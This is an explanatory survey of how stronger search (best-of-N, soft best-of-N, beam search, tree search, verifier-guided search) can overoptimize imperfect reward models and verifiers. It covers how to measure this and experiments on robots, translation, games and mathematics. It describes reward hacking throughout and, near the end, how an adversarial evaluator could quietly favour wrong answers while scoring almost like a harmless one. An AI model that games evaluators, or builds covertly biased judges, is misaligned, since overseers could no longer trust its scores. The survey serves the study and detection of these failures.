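Human judgement is closest to what designers usually care about, but these experiments need a lot of it. Measuring a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons, so a curve with ten levels of pressure takes 25,000. People also make systematic mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A reward model trained on such feedback would reward the trick, and the same people would approve of it if their judgement were used as the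 reference.

A gold reward model is much cheaper than human raters. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used one with 7 billion parameters to score answers to 2,000 prompts after every 300 training steps. For one complete run, this took about 18 hours on a single graphics processor. However, reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people, so Gao and colleagues warn that results from gold models might not transfer to real settings.

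Exact checkers and simulators can score an answer without first learning what a good one looks like. Laidlaw and colleagues used simulators of road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy was the vehicles' average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The simulator can calculate both for any behaviour, however unusual. But someone still has to decide that commuting time is what matters, and a formula that omitted accidents would not count any harm from accidents the search caused.

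When the evaluator and the reference share a blind spot, comparing their scores hides amplification because the search raises both by exploiting the same error. Suppose that true quality and the shared error each have a standard deviation of 1, and that the evaluator has an additional error with a standard deviation of 0.5. All three are independent and normally distributed. At N = 1,000, the average proxy score is 4.86 and the average reference score is 4.32, so the gap appears to be 0.54. But true quality has risen by only 2.16, so the real gap is 2.70. If the shared error were more common in bad answers, true quality could fall while both scores rose.

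A good way to detect this problem is to have a different kind of reference, such as people or an exact checker, grade a sample of the answers selected at the highest pressure. Agreement between the evaluator and the original reference cannot reveal the problem, and checking that reference on ordinary answers may miss it, since strong search can find errors that ordinary answers rarely contain.

### Putting both scores on one scale

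Reward model scores have no natural zero or unit. The models usually learn from comparisons, and the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's scores so that the original language model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

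The researchers set the unit of the proxy scores differently, rescaling them until the preferences they implied best matched the gold model's degrees of preference. This corrected a problem with the training labels. The gold model had always marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, even when the difference was tiny, which left the smaller proxy models with badly calibrated confidence.

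Wolf et al. and Laidlaw et al. both standardize the two scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a search experiment, the mean and variance used for this scaling should be computed from the original model's outputs and kept fixed at every level of pressure, as in Laidlaw et al.'s definition. Recomputing them at each N would set both average scores to zero every time, so the gap between them would always be zero.

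### Looking beyond the average gap

Even on a common scale, an average can hide the errors that matter most. If the evaluator overrates 1% of the selected answers by 9.9 points and underrates the other 99% by 0.1, the average gap is zero, but a stronger search would favour the overrated answers. Wolf and colleagues criticize the usual comparison of averages for this reason. They say it misses differences among high-scoring answers, where such differences matter most to further optimization.

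Their alternative is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the whole distribution of proxy scores with the whole distribution of reference scores. It starts with a similarity function that equals 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its square is

average similarity between pairs of proxy scores + average similarity between pairs of reference scores − 2 × average similarity between a proxy score and a reference score.

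If both sets of scores have the same distribution, the result is about zero. It is larger when one set has a longer tail than the other, even if their averages match.

Wolf and colleagues trained a language model of 410 million parameters against small reward models, which they retrained between rounds but kept fixed within each round. In every round, the gap between proxy and gold scores started to grow again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. The averages alone had suggested that the gap was shrinking from round to round. Some of these runs went beyond 200 nats, and best-of-N would need about 10^87 samples to reach that divergence.

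The measure ignores which proxy score belongs to which answer. If the scores are spread symmetrically around zero, an evaluator that ranked every answer in reverse order could have a discrepancy of zero. The measure also doesn't show which set of scores is higher. It is therefore most useful alongside a measure that compares each answer's two scores, such as the average gap among the answers with the highest proxy scores.

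### Does accuracy predict the loss from search?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better of two answers in a fixed test set. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether accuracy predicts what happens under optimization, which would spare researchers much of the work of running search experiments. The team trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served as the gold reference with the other nine as evaluators, which gave 90 pairs.

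For each pair, the researchers optimized a language model against the evaluator and, separately, against the gold model. They divided the improvement in gold score from using the evaluator by the improvement from using the gold model. They call this the normalised drop ratio, although a higher value is better. A value of 1 means that optimizing against the imperfect evaluator raised the gold score as much as optimizing against the gold model did, and a negative value means that it lowered the gold score.

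Accuracy predicted this outcome only moderately well. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and evaluators with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-N when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and for reinforcement learning, which pushed the model further, when the test compared the best answers with middling ones.

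If true quality were normally distributed and a proxy's only errors were independent normal noise, its accuracy would determine how much of each proxy gain was real. Accuracy would equal 1/2 + arcsin(√f)/π, where f is the fraction of the proxy score's variance that comes from true quality. An accuracy of 75% would correspond to f = 0.5, and 85% to about 0.8. Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically and found evaluators that did not fit it, which suggests that some of the evaluators' errors were not simple noise.

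The choice of reference also changed the shape of the curves. The gold score hardly fell as N grew when the gold model had been trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every evaluator when 15% of the gold model's training labels had been flipped. Part of that fall may come from the reference's own errors, so a reversal is much more convincing if it also appears with a second, independently built reference.

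## Varying the number of samples

Best-of-N is the simplest search to vary because the model and the evaluator stay frozen and the only setting is the number of samples, N. For each N, averaging the winning samples' proxy and reference scores over many prompts gives one point on each score's curve.

### One pool of answers for every N

Drawing fresh answers for each N is wasteful. Getting one winner at each power of two from N = 1 to N = 256 takes 511 answers per prompt, and a single winner is a noisy estimate of the average.

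An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, gives a better method. The experimenter draws one pool of P answers per prompt, with P at least as large as the largest N of interest, and calculates the average result over every possible subset of size N. There is no need to list the subsets. If the pool is sorted by proxy score from lowest to highest, the answer in position i wins a subset only when the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

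C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(P, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate for that N is the average of the reference scores, weighted by these shares.

Suppose that a pool contains four answers to a mathematics problem and that the evaluator gives its highest and lowest scores to wrong ones.

| N | Lowest score (wrong) | Second lowest (right) | Second highest (right) | Highest score (wrong) | Estimated accuracy |
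|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The estimate is unbiased at every N, unlike the shortcut of drawing N answers from the pool with replacement. When N equals the size of a large pool, drawing with replacement misses the top answer about 37% of the time.

Sharing a pool of answers reduces noise in two ways. First, each answer appears in many subsets, which can roughly halve the variance compared with splitting the same pool into separate groups of N. Second, every N uses the same answers, so a pool with unusually good answers tends to shift neighbouring points on the curve together. This makes the change from one N to the next less noisy, so a reversal is easier to detect.

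The resulting curves are smooth, but they can be less reliable at large N than they look. The top answer in a pool of P answers has a weight of N/P, so it has half the total weight when N = P/2 and all of it when N = P. As N approaches P, only averaging over prompts reduces the noise. Error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, and the pool should ideally be several times larger than the largest N.

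As its reference, *WebGPT* used a second reward model trained on a separate part of the data. This model predicted human preferences well up to N = 64, but according to the paper, it would probably be too optimistic at large enough N, because selection would eventually overoptimize it too.

### Soft best-of-N

An experimenter can also vary the pressure while keeping N fixed. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) selects one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × proxy score), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, so the output is the same as an ordinary sample from the model. As β grows, the method approaches best-of-N. With three candidates that score 0, 1 and 2, the method selects the top one 67% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

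Varying β is useful in an experiment because the candidates and the amount of computation are the same at every setting. β is also continuous, whereas the smallest step in best-of-N, from one sample to two, already adds substantial selection. But the effect of a given β depends on the spread of the evaluator's scores, and the pressure can never exceed that of best-of-N with the same pool.

For a fixed β, adding candidates brings soft best-of-N closer to the exponential tilt. This is the distribution obtained by multiplying each answer's original probability by e^(β × proxy score) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. It has the highest average proxy score possible for its KL divergence from the original distribution, and it is also the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilt from soft best-of-N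 is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. With 1,000 candidates, this bound is 0.04 nats at β = 5, but 5.5 nats at β = 10, which is too loose to be of much use.

Khalaf and colleagues approximate the tilt with a method that has one adjustable parameter. The method, Best-of-Poisson, is best-of-N with N equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the tilt's at the same average proxy score.

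### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used the subset estimator to measure how their gold model's score changed with N when each of the smaller proxy models selected the answers. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over N = 1 fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for each proxy (this β is unrelated to the setting in soft best-of-N).

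The two terms closely match the distinction between noise and other errors. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the winner's average score is between 1.30 and 1.35 times d for every N from 10 to 60,000. Normal noise alone would therefore produce an almost straight line in d, and βd² measures the departure from that line.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak comes at N = 100, for example, the gold score would not fall back to its N = 1 level until N reached about 5 million. A reversal can therefore be well established even though no practical N scores below the N = 1 level.

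The researchers chose this formula after trying several on data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. A formula chosen this way may fit only the data used to choose it, so they then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They found no equally good formula for the proxy scores, which rose faster at high divergence than their fits had predicted. This makes the gap between proxy and gold scores harder to predict than the gold score alone.

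Both constants changed smoothly with proxy size. β fell as size increased, so larger proxies allowed more selection before the gold score began to fall. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

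These averages hide how irregular the process can be on a single question. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy had 12 million parameters.

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
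| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, "sponge", is selected at N = 10, but "tornado" is selected at a larger N. The last row also shows an error in the gold model used as the reference, which scores "pothole" above "sponge".

### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Gao and colleagues also trained the language model against the same proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold score followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), in which α was the same for every proxy size and β fell as the proxies grew. Some differences between the two methods remained when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-N did, but its gold score peaked higher. The point where the gold score starts to fall under best-of-N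 is therefore only a rough guide to where it would start to fall in reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tested whether a more capable language model exploits a reward model more. They repeated both kinds of search with a 6-billion-parameter model in place of the 1.2-billion one. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from the search, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The gold score also peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and therefore at almost the same N for best-of-N.

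This is mild evidence against the idea that sampling candidates from a better model exposes more of the evaluator's mistakes. But it covers only two model sizes from one family, and Gui and colleagues later found that the risk of reward hacking depended on which language model was paired with which reward model.

### How much pressure the training data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived and tested one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They conclude that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence, so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

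The theory treats each possible answer's true quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Two separate arguments then limit the gain:

- A selection rule that moves K nats away from a model that ignores quality cannot raise average quality by more than σ√(2K), however good the evaluator is.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they carry no information about any others. On average at most 2pM of these answers are relevant to the prompt, so even a perfect reading of the data can do no better than pick the best of them. This limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

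The second limit rises very slowly. If pM is 1,000, it is 3.90σ, and ten times as much data raises it only to 4.45σ.

The two limits meet when K is about log(pM), and Aouad and colleagues recommend choosing K accordingly. Less pressure leaves some of the evaluator's information unused, and more pressure selects on differences that the evaluator could not have learned from its training data. However, the recommendation only loosely determines the number of samples, N. The best result that the researchers prove achievable replaces M with roughly its square root inside the logarithm. This changes the gain by a factor of at most about √2, but it changes N much more because N depends exponentially on K. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the matching N could be anywhere from about 2,000 to more than a million.

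The theory also doesn't predict that the gold score will eventually fall. Its evaluator makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so pressure beyond the limit neither helps nor hurts. When the gold score falls in a real experiment, the reward model must have learned something that its data did not justify.

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000 for each proxy. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, calculated the gold score for N up to 8,192 with the subset estimator, and recorded the score's peak.

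For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M, so the returns to data clearly diminish. The exact formula is less certain. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and the difference from the √log M fit was not statistically significant for this proxy, though it was for the larger proxies when they learned from noiseless labels.

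The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that flipped 33.6% of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with an approximate exponential tilt. It also held even though the theory assumes normally distributed gold scores and the actual scores were not normally distributed. But the researchers increased M only by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they do not test the advice about how much pressure to apply.

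### A robot with a faulty simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, chose the evaluator's errors themselves, whereas in the experiments above nobody knows exactly what the errors are. Their simulated robot ran on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Every few steps, the model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each. The robot then carried out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress on the task.

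The evaluator in this study combines the simulator that makes the predictions with a scoring formula written by the researchers, so it is not a learned objective. The advantage is that the same simulator and formula, without the errors, can serve as the reference. The researchers tested three faults: random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and one that responded too strongly. They also ran the search with the accurate simulator as the verifier, which separates the effects of searching from those of the faults.

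Sixty test cases, each run ten times, gave these results. Safe completion means that the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint.

| | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, faulty verifiers (average of three) | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| N = 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, search with a faulty verifier still beat no search. It achieved about half of a perfect verifier's improvement in safe completion, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. Search with the perfect verifier already reached about 50% safe completion at N = 5, so larger values of N offered little further benefit to offset their risk.

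Some groups of tasks did much worse as N grew. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, where the verifier predicted too strong a response from the arm, safe completion fell from 82% (41 of 50 episodes) at N = 30 to 70% (35 of 50) at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues state that they picked out such groups after seeing the results, and that the groups overlap. With many noisy curves, some will fall by chance. A comparison with 18 runs per case showed a similar drop in this group, from 77% to 64%, but a weaker one in another highlighted group.

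The 82% to 70% case does not fit the definition of a reversal either, because the average proxy score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75. That cannot happen when an evaluator picks from a growing pool of answers to one prompt. But each choice a robot makes changes the situation in which it makes the next, so the averages at N = 30 and N = 75 come from different situations.

The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with errors in object positions are a better example. As N increased from 30 to 75, the proxy score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate simulator's score for the same actions fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. The number of episodes completed safely fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. The researchers also selected this group after the fact.

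### Unsafe actions that look safe

The researchers counted individual mistakes, which were actions that the verifier predicted to be safe but that broke a constraint in the accurate simulator. This count does not depend on picking out the worst groups. It excludes unsafe actions taken because the verifier predicted the violation but gave more weight to progress on the task, which can happen even with a perfect verifier. The count used the 40 easier cases, for which the researchers had kept detailed records.

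For errors in object positions, they went back to decisions where all 75 candidates had been saved and looked at only the first N. At each decision they discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the best task score. This rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. Since the situations and candidates were the same, changes in the robot's earlier choices cannot explain the increase.

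Part of it may come from decisions that the count excludes at small N. With five candidates, the verifier predicted a violation for all five in 268 decisions. The count leaves these out, and there were none at N = 75. Situations where it is hard to find a safe-looking action are probably dangerous, so including them would tend to raise the count for five candidates.

Separate runs at each N gave similar results for the two faults in the arm's response, with increases from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. Total violations across all 60 cases were still lower at N = 75 than at N = 1 for both faults. The search seems to have removed many dangers that the verifier could predict but selected more that it could not. A safety filter that relies on the same predictions would miss these unpredicted dangers.

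Khattar and colleagues also tried soft best-of-N with 75 candidates. The best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% when object positions contained errors. Each figure is the best of several settings, so the optimizer's curse makes it somewhat too high. Two of the figures exceed the 49.8% that the perfect verifier achieved with ordinary best-of-N. Unless this is chance, the scoring formula itself must be imperfect, since it looks only five steps ahead.

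### Weak and adversarial evaluators in mathematics

For mathematics problems, the reference can be an exact checker. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to generate up to 512 solutions to each problem, and selected among them with a reward model trained on ratings of general conversation.

| Test | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
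|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Performance on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two other reward models. Pessimistic scoring, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar-looking answers, prevented most of the decline.

The top-ranked solutions at large N suggest what the reward model was responding to. In one example, the solution ranked first out of 1,000 was long and laid out in steps, but it contained an arithmetic mistake and ignored the instructions for presenting the final answer. A short, correct and properly presented solution to another problem ranked 976th. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most solutions contained the right answer, but not all presented it as instructed. Some of the measured decline may therefore be a failure to follow the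 format, which is a real fault but less worrying than a preference for bad reasoning.

This reward model is weak, but nothing in its training pushed it towards wrong answers. A deliberately adversarial evaluator can do far more damage while looking almost the same. To build one, an experimenter could take a weak evaluator's score W and a much better judge's score S, and select solutions by

(1 − ε) × W − ε × S.

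With a small ε, this follows the weak evaluator except when two solutions are nearly tied, and then it tends to choose the worse one. Suppose that W and S are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and that S measures true quality. At N = 100 the winners have these average scores:

| ε | Weak evaluator's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
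| 0.1 | 2.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 2.43 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | −0.33 |

At ε = 0.2, the search has lost more than four fifths of its benefit, but the weak evaluator's score has dropped by only 3% because selection at ε = 0 already maximizes W. Near that maximum, a small change of direction lowers W in proportion to ε², while true quality falls in proportion to ε.

The two kinds of evaluator also call for different precautions. Stopping at the right N would have kept accuracy at its peak with the weak reward model on GSM8K. With the adversarial evaluator at ε = 0.3, true quality is already below the baseline at N = 10 and falls further as N grows, so the only safe setting is no selection. Checking the selected samples with the weak evaluator, or with another trained on the same data, would probably not reveal the problem, but checking their final answers would.

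An evaluator can mark down correct solutions this consistently only if it has information about which ones are correct, so ordinary training errors are unlikely to take this form. The calculation shows how much harm an evaluator could do even if it closely resembles a harmless one.

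## Varying the planning budget

In best-of-N, the evaluator scores only finished answers, so its scores don't affect which answers the model generates. A planner builds its output in stages, using the evaluator to score unfinished versions. It drops those with low scores and extends the rest, so the scores determine which candidates it generates next. If the evaluator scores every promising start too low, the planner never reaches the good endings, no matter how much budget remains.

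Optimization pressure builds up quickly when a planner selects at every step. Suppose the planner generates eight possible next steps, keeps the one with the highest score, and does this ten times. Each choice applies 3 bits of selection, so the whole search applies up to 30 bits while generating only 80 steps. Best-of-N would need about a billion samples to apply as much. Errors also accumulate. If each choice has a 5% chance of discarding the last path that could still succeed, such a path remains 60% of the time after ten choices and 21% of the time after thirty.

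A planning budget includes how far ahead the planner looks, how many candidates it keeps and how often it replans, and these can have different effects. A larger budget may not raise the proxy score. A wider search compares more candidates at each step, and the added ones can displace a path that a narrower search would have kept. Experiments therefore need to report the proxy score at each budget, but some of the experiments below do not.

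### Deeper search in artificial games

Researchers first studied this problem in the 1980s, in programs that play two-player games by minimax. Such a program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move available. Looking further ahead usually improves play in games like chess, but Dana Nau, Judea Pearl and others found artificial games in which it made play worse, an effect called game-tree pathology.

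One of these games is board splitting, which Abramson (2013) used for experiments in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a paper written in the 1980s. Two players take turns splitting a board of randomly placed 1s and 0s and keeping one part, until one square is left. One player wins if it holds a 1, and the other wins if it holds a 0. Counting the 1s is a fairly accurate way to judge a board, and it becomes more accurate as the board shrinks. Even so, on large enough boards, programs that relied on the count chose worse moves when they looked further ahead.

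This happens because minimax can multiply errors. A position is lost only if every move leads to a position that the opponent can win, so misjudging any one of those positions makes a lost position look won. With two moves to choose from, this doubles a small error rate. The level above cancels some of the errors, because a won position may have a second winning move. In an evenly balanced game where the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated, a small error rate still grows about 1.5 times with each extra round of lookahead (one move by each player). It grows 2.0 times with three moves to choose from and 3.9 times with ten. Looking further ahead helps only if the evaluation improves faster than this as the end of the game approaches.

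Abramson kept the search the same but added a check to the evaluation for patterns that guarantee a win, such as a complete row of 1s. In 100 random games per setting, the new evaluation produced no pathology in any setting where the simple count had. The simple count did not detect forced wins, and deeper search made those errors more likely to affect the choice of move.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise three conditions that Nau and others later identified. Pathology is worst when each position offers many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation gives few distinct scores. It occurred in some sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

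Many modern game programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. It runs simulations, each of which adds a position to a tree of possible continuations. It judges a move by the average score of the positions explored beneath it. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested it on artificial games. From a won position, one move always kept the win, and each other move lost it with a probability that they set. They compared the program's accuracy after 10 simulations with its accuracy after up to 100,000.

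When every alternative move lost, more simulations led to worse decisions for every reported evaluation function, number of moves and exploration setting. When each alternative had a 0.9 probability of losing, this happened mainly with many moves and broad exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. For chess, the researchers estimated that more than 90% of the alternative moves lose the advantage in 40–50% of the positions they sampled.

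They also proved that the decline can occur even with a perfect evaluator if the search explores very broadly. In a game with two moves per position where the wrong one always loses, the share of won positions is higher beneath a winning move than beneath a losing one. This difference halves with every level and is only 0.1 percentage points ten levels down. As the budget grows, a search that spreads its simulations evenly averages over more of these deep positions, so the two moves' average scores get closer even though the evaluator scores each position correctly.

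A decline in performance with more planning is therefore weaker evidence against the evaluator than a decline with larger N in best-of-N. Where a perfect evaluator exists, researchers can test whether the planner alone causes the decline by repeating the sweep with that evaluator, as Khattar and colleagues did for their robot.

### Wider beams in machine translation

Machine translation is a clearer case, from systems people really used. A neural translation model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the original sentence and the translation so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a translation gives the probability of the whole translation, which is the proxy score. Beam search extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable ones after each word. The number it keeps is the beam size. The usual reference score is BLEU, which measures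 overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that wider beams in neural systems led to higher model scores, but that BLEU peaked and then fell in almost all of the eight language pairs they tested. In older statistical systems, wider beams had generally improved both model scores and translation quality. The best beam size for the neural systems ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Dividing each score by the length of the translation moved most of the peaks to beam sizes between 30 and 50, but quality still fell beyond them.

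Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search algorithm that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the algorithm can safely abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German.

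| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model assigned its highest probability to an empty translation. This can happen because the probabilities of the words in a translation are multiplied together. If a model assigns a probability of 80% to each word in a good 20-word translation, the whole translation has a probability of only about 1.2%, so an empty translation with a probability of 2% ranks above it. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and the empty translation ranked first for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. Three other models had the same fault, although the strongest of them ranked the empty translation first for only 25.8% of sentences.

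Exact search is the cleanest end point for a sweep of planning budgets because it misses no candidates, so a bad output can only come from the objective. At any smaller budget, the output also depends on which candidates the search happens to miss. The curve ends at exact search, since no larger budget could find a higher proxy score. A researcher who had stopped at a beam of 10 would have seen wider search improving the translations.

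The result of exact search does not show how much harm practical search would do, because even a beam of 100 missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. Exact search is also rarely possible, because with most evaluators, extending an output can raise its score.

Further tests showed that the error was a preference for short outputs. On about half of the test set, where a slower version of exact search could finish, Stahlberg and Byrne forced that search to match the length of the beam-search translation. BLEU was then 37.0 for both methods. When they instead divided scores by length, exact search reached 36.4 and a beam of 10 reached 36.3. They point out that this is below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search, so dividing by length does not fix the model. But with either adjustment for length, exact search did not score measurably worse than beam search on these sentences.

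### Game agents with more simulations than usual

MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learns its own model of a game and plans with Monte Carlo tree search inside that model. Its networks predict the next state, the reward, and either the chance of winning or the expected score. After training, an experimenter can freeze these networks and change only the number of search simulations per move.

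In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) varied the planning budget in five games. They trained their agents with 16 simulations per move in the board games and 18 in the Atari games, then tested them with budgets that ran into the thousands. Play kept improving in 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. It stayed the same in Pong, where the agent already achieved the best possible score. It declined in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the budget reached thousands of simulations.

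The researchers suggest that errors in the learned model may explain the decline. During training the model predicted only five steps ahead, but larger budgets take the search much deeper. In the board games, the search tree averages about 15 moves deep with 400 simulations and 30 with more than 10,000. When the researchers turned the model's internal states back into images, the images became less accurate with each predicted step, especially in the Atari games. Small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout were blurred or missing.

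Averaging can compensate for such errors. In Go, the predicted values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their average over many steps was much more accurate than single predictions, which could explain why deeper search still helped. The researchers measured this effect in Go, Gomoku and Pong but not in the two games where play declined, so their explanation of the decline remains a conjecture. They reported how well the agents played, but not how highly the planner rated its chosen moves at each budget, so they have not yet shown that the decline is a reversal.

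In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied how planning contributes to MuZero's performance on eight tasks, including Go, the puzzle game Sokoban and simulated robots. Training budgets ranged from 10 to 150 simulations per move. An agent trained with almost no planning reached a median of 46.7% of full MuZero's performance. Using deeper search only to compute better learning targets raised this to 68.5%, and using search only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7%. They concluded that planning is most useful during training, and that planning only two steps ahead often works surprisingly well, even in Go.

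Much of the benefit of a larger training budget may come from better networks, which is a further reason to freeze the networks in a planning sweep. Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents larger planning budgets and tested them in unseen mazes. With a good enough model, planning could make up for small changes in the environment, but it did not produce strong generalization by itself.

### Verifier-guided search in mathematics

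Language models can plan in a similar way, writing a solution step by step while a verifier scores the partial solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. The verifier was either an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, or a process reward model, which judges whether the steps so far are correct. The search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept.

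They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. With a single finished solution, guided search was far ahead of repeated sampling. On the GSM8K word problems, search with a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points, but the lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 guided search was about 5 points behind. On the harder MATH problems, search with an outcome value model fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

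The disadvantage was largest on difficult problems. This table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points. DeepSeekMath 7B wrote the solutions, and an outcome value model guided the search.

| Problems | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
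| Level 5, after training only on levels 1–4 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Coverage under guided search still rose with the number of finished solutions, though more slowly than under repeated sampling, so these figures do not show that more search made the results worse. Coverage also favours repeated sampling, which produces more varied solutions and does not have to choose among them. In practice someone has to pick one answer, and an imperfect verifier might pick a wrong one from the more varied set.

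A second sweep comes closer to testing optimization pressure. In the first sweep, the search always kept one candidate in eight, so selection was equally strict throughout. In the second, the researchers made selection stricter by increasing the number of candidates while still keeping only 8 solutions. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77–89% of failed searches with an outcome value model, the search discarded every usable partial solution it had at some step. They also tried up to 256 candidates at the first step. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one usable candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one rose little, levelled off or fell.

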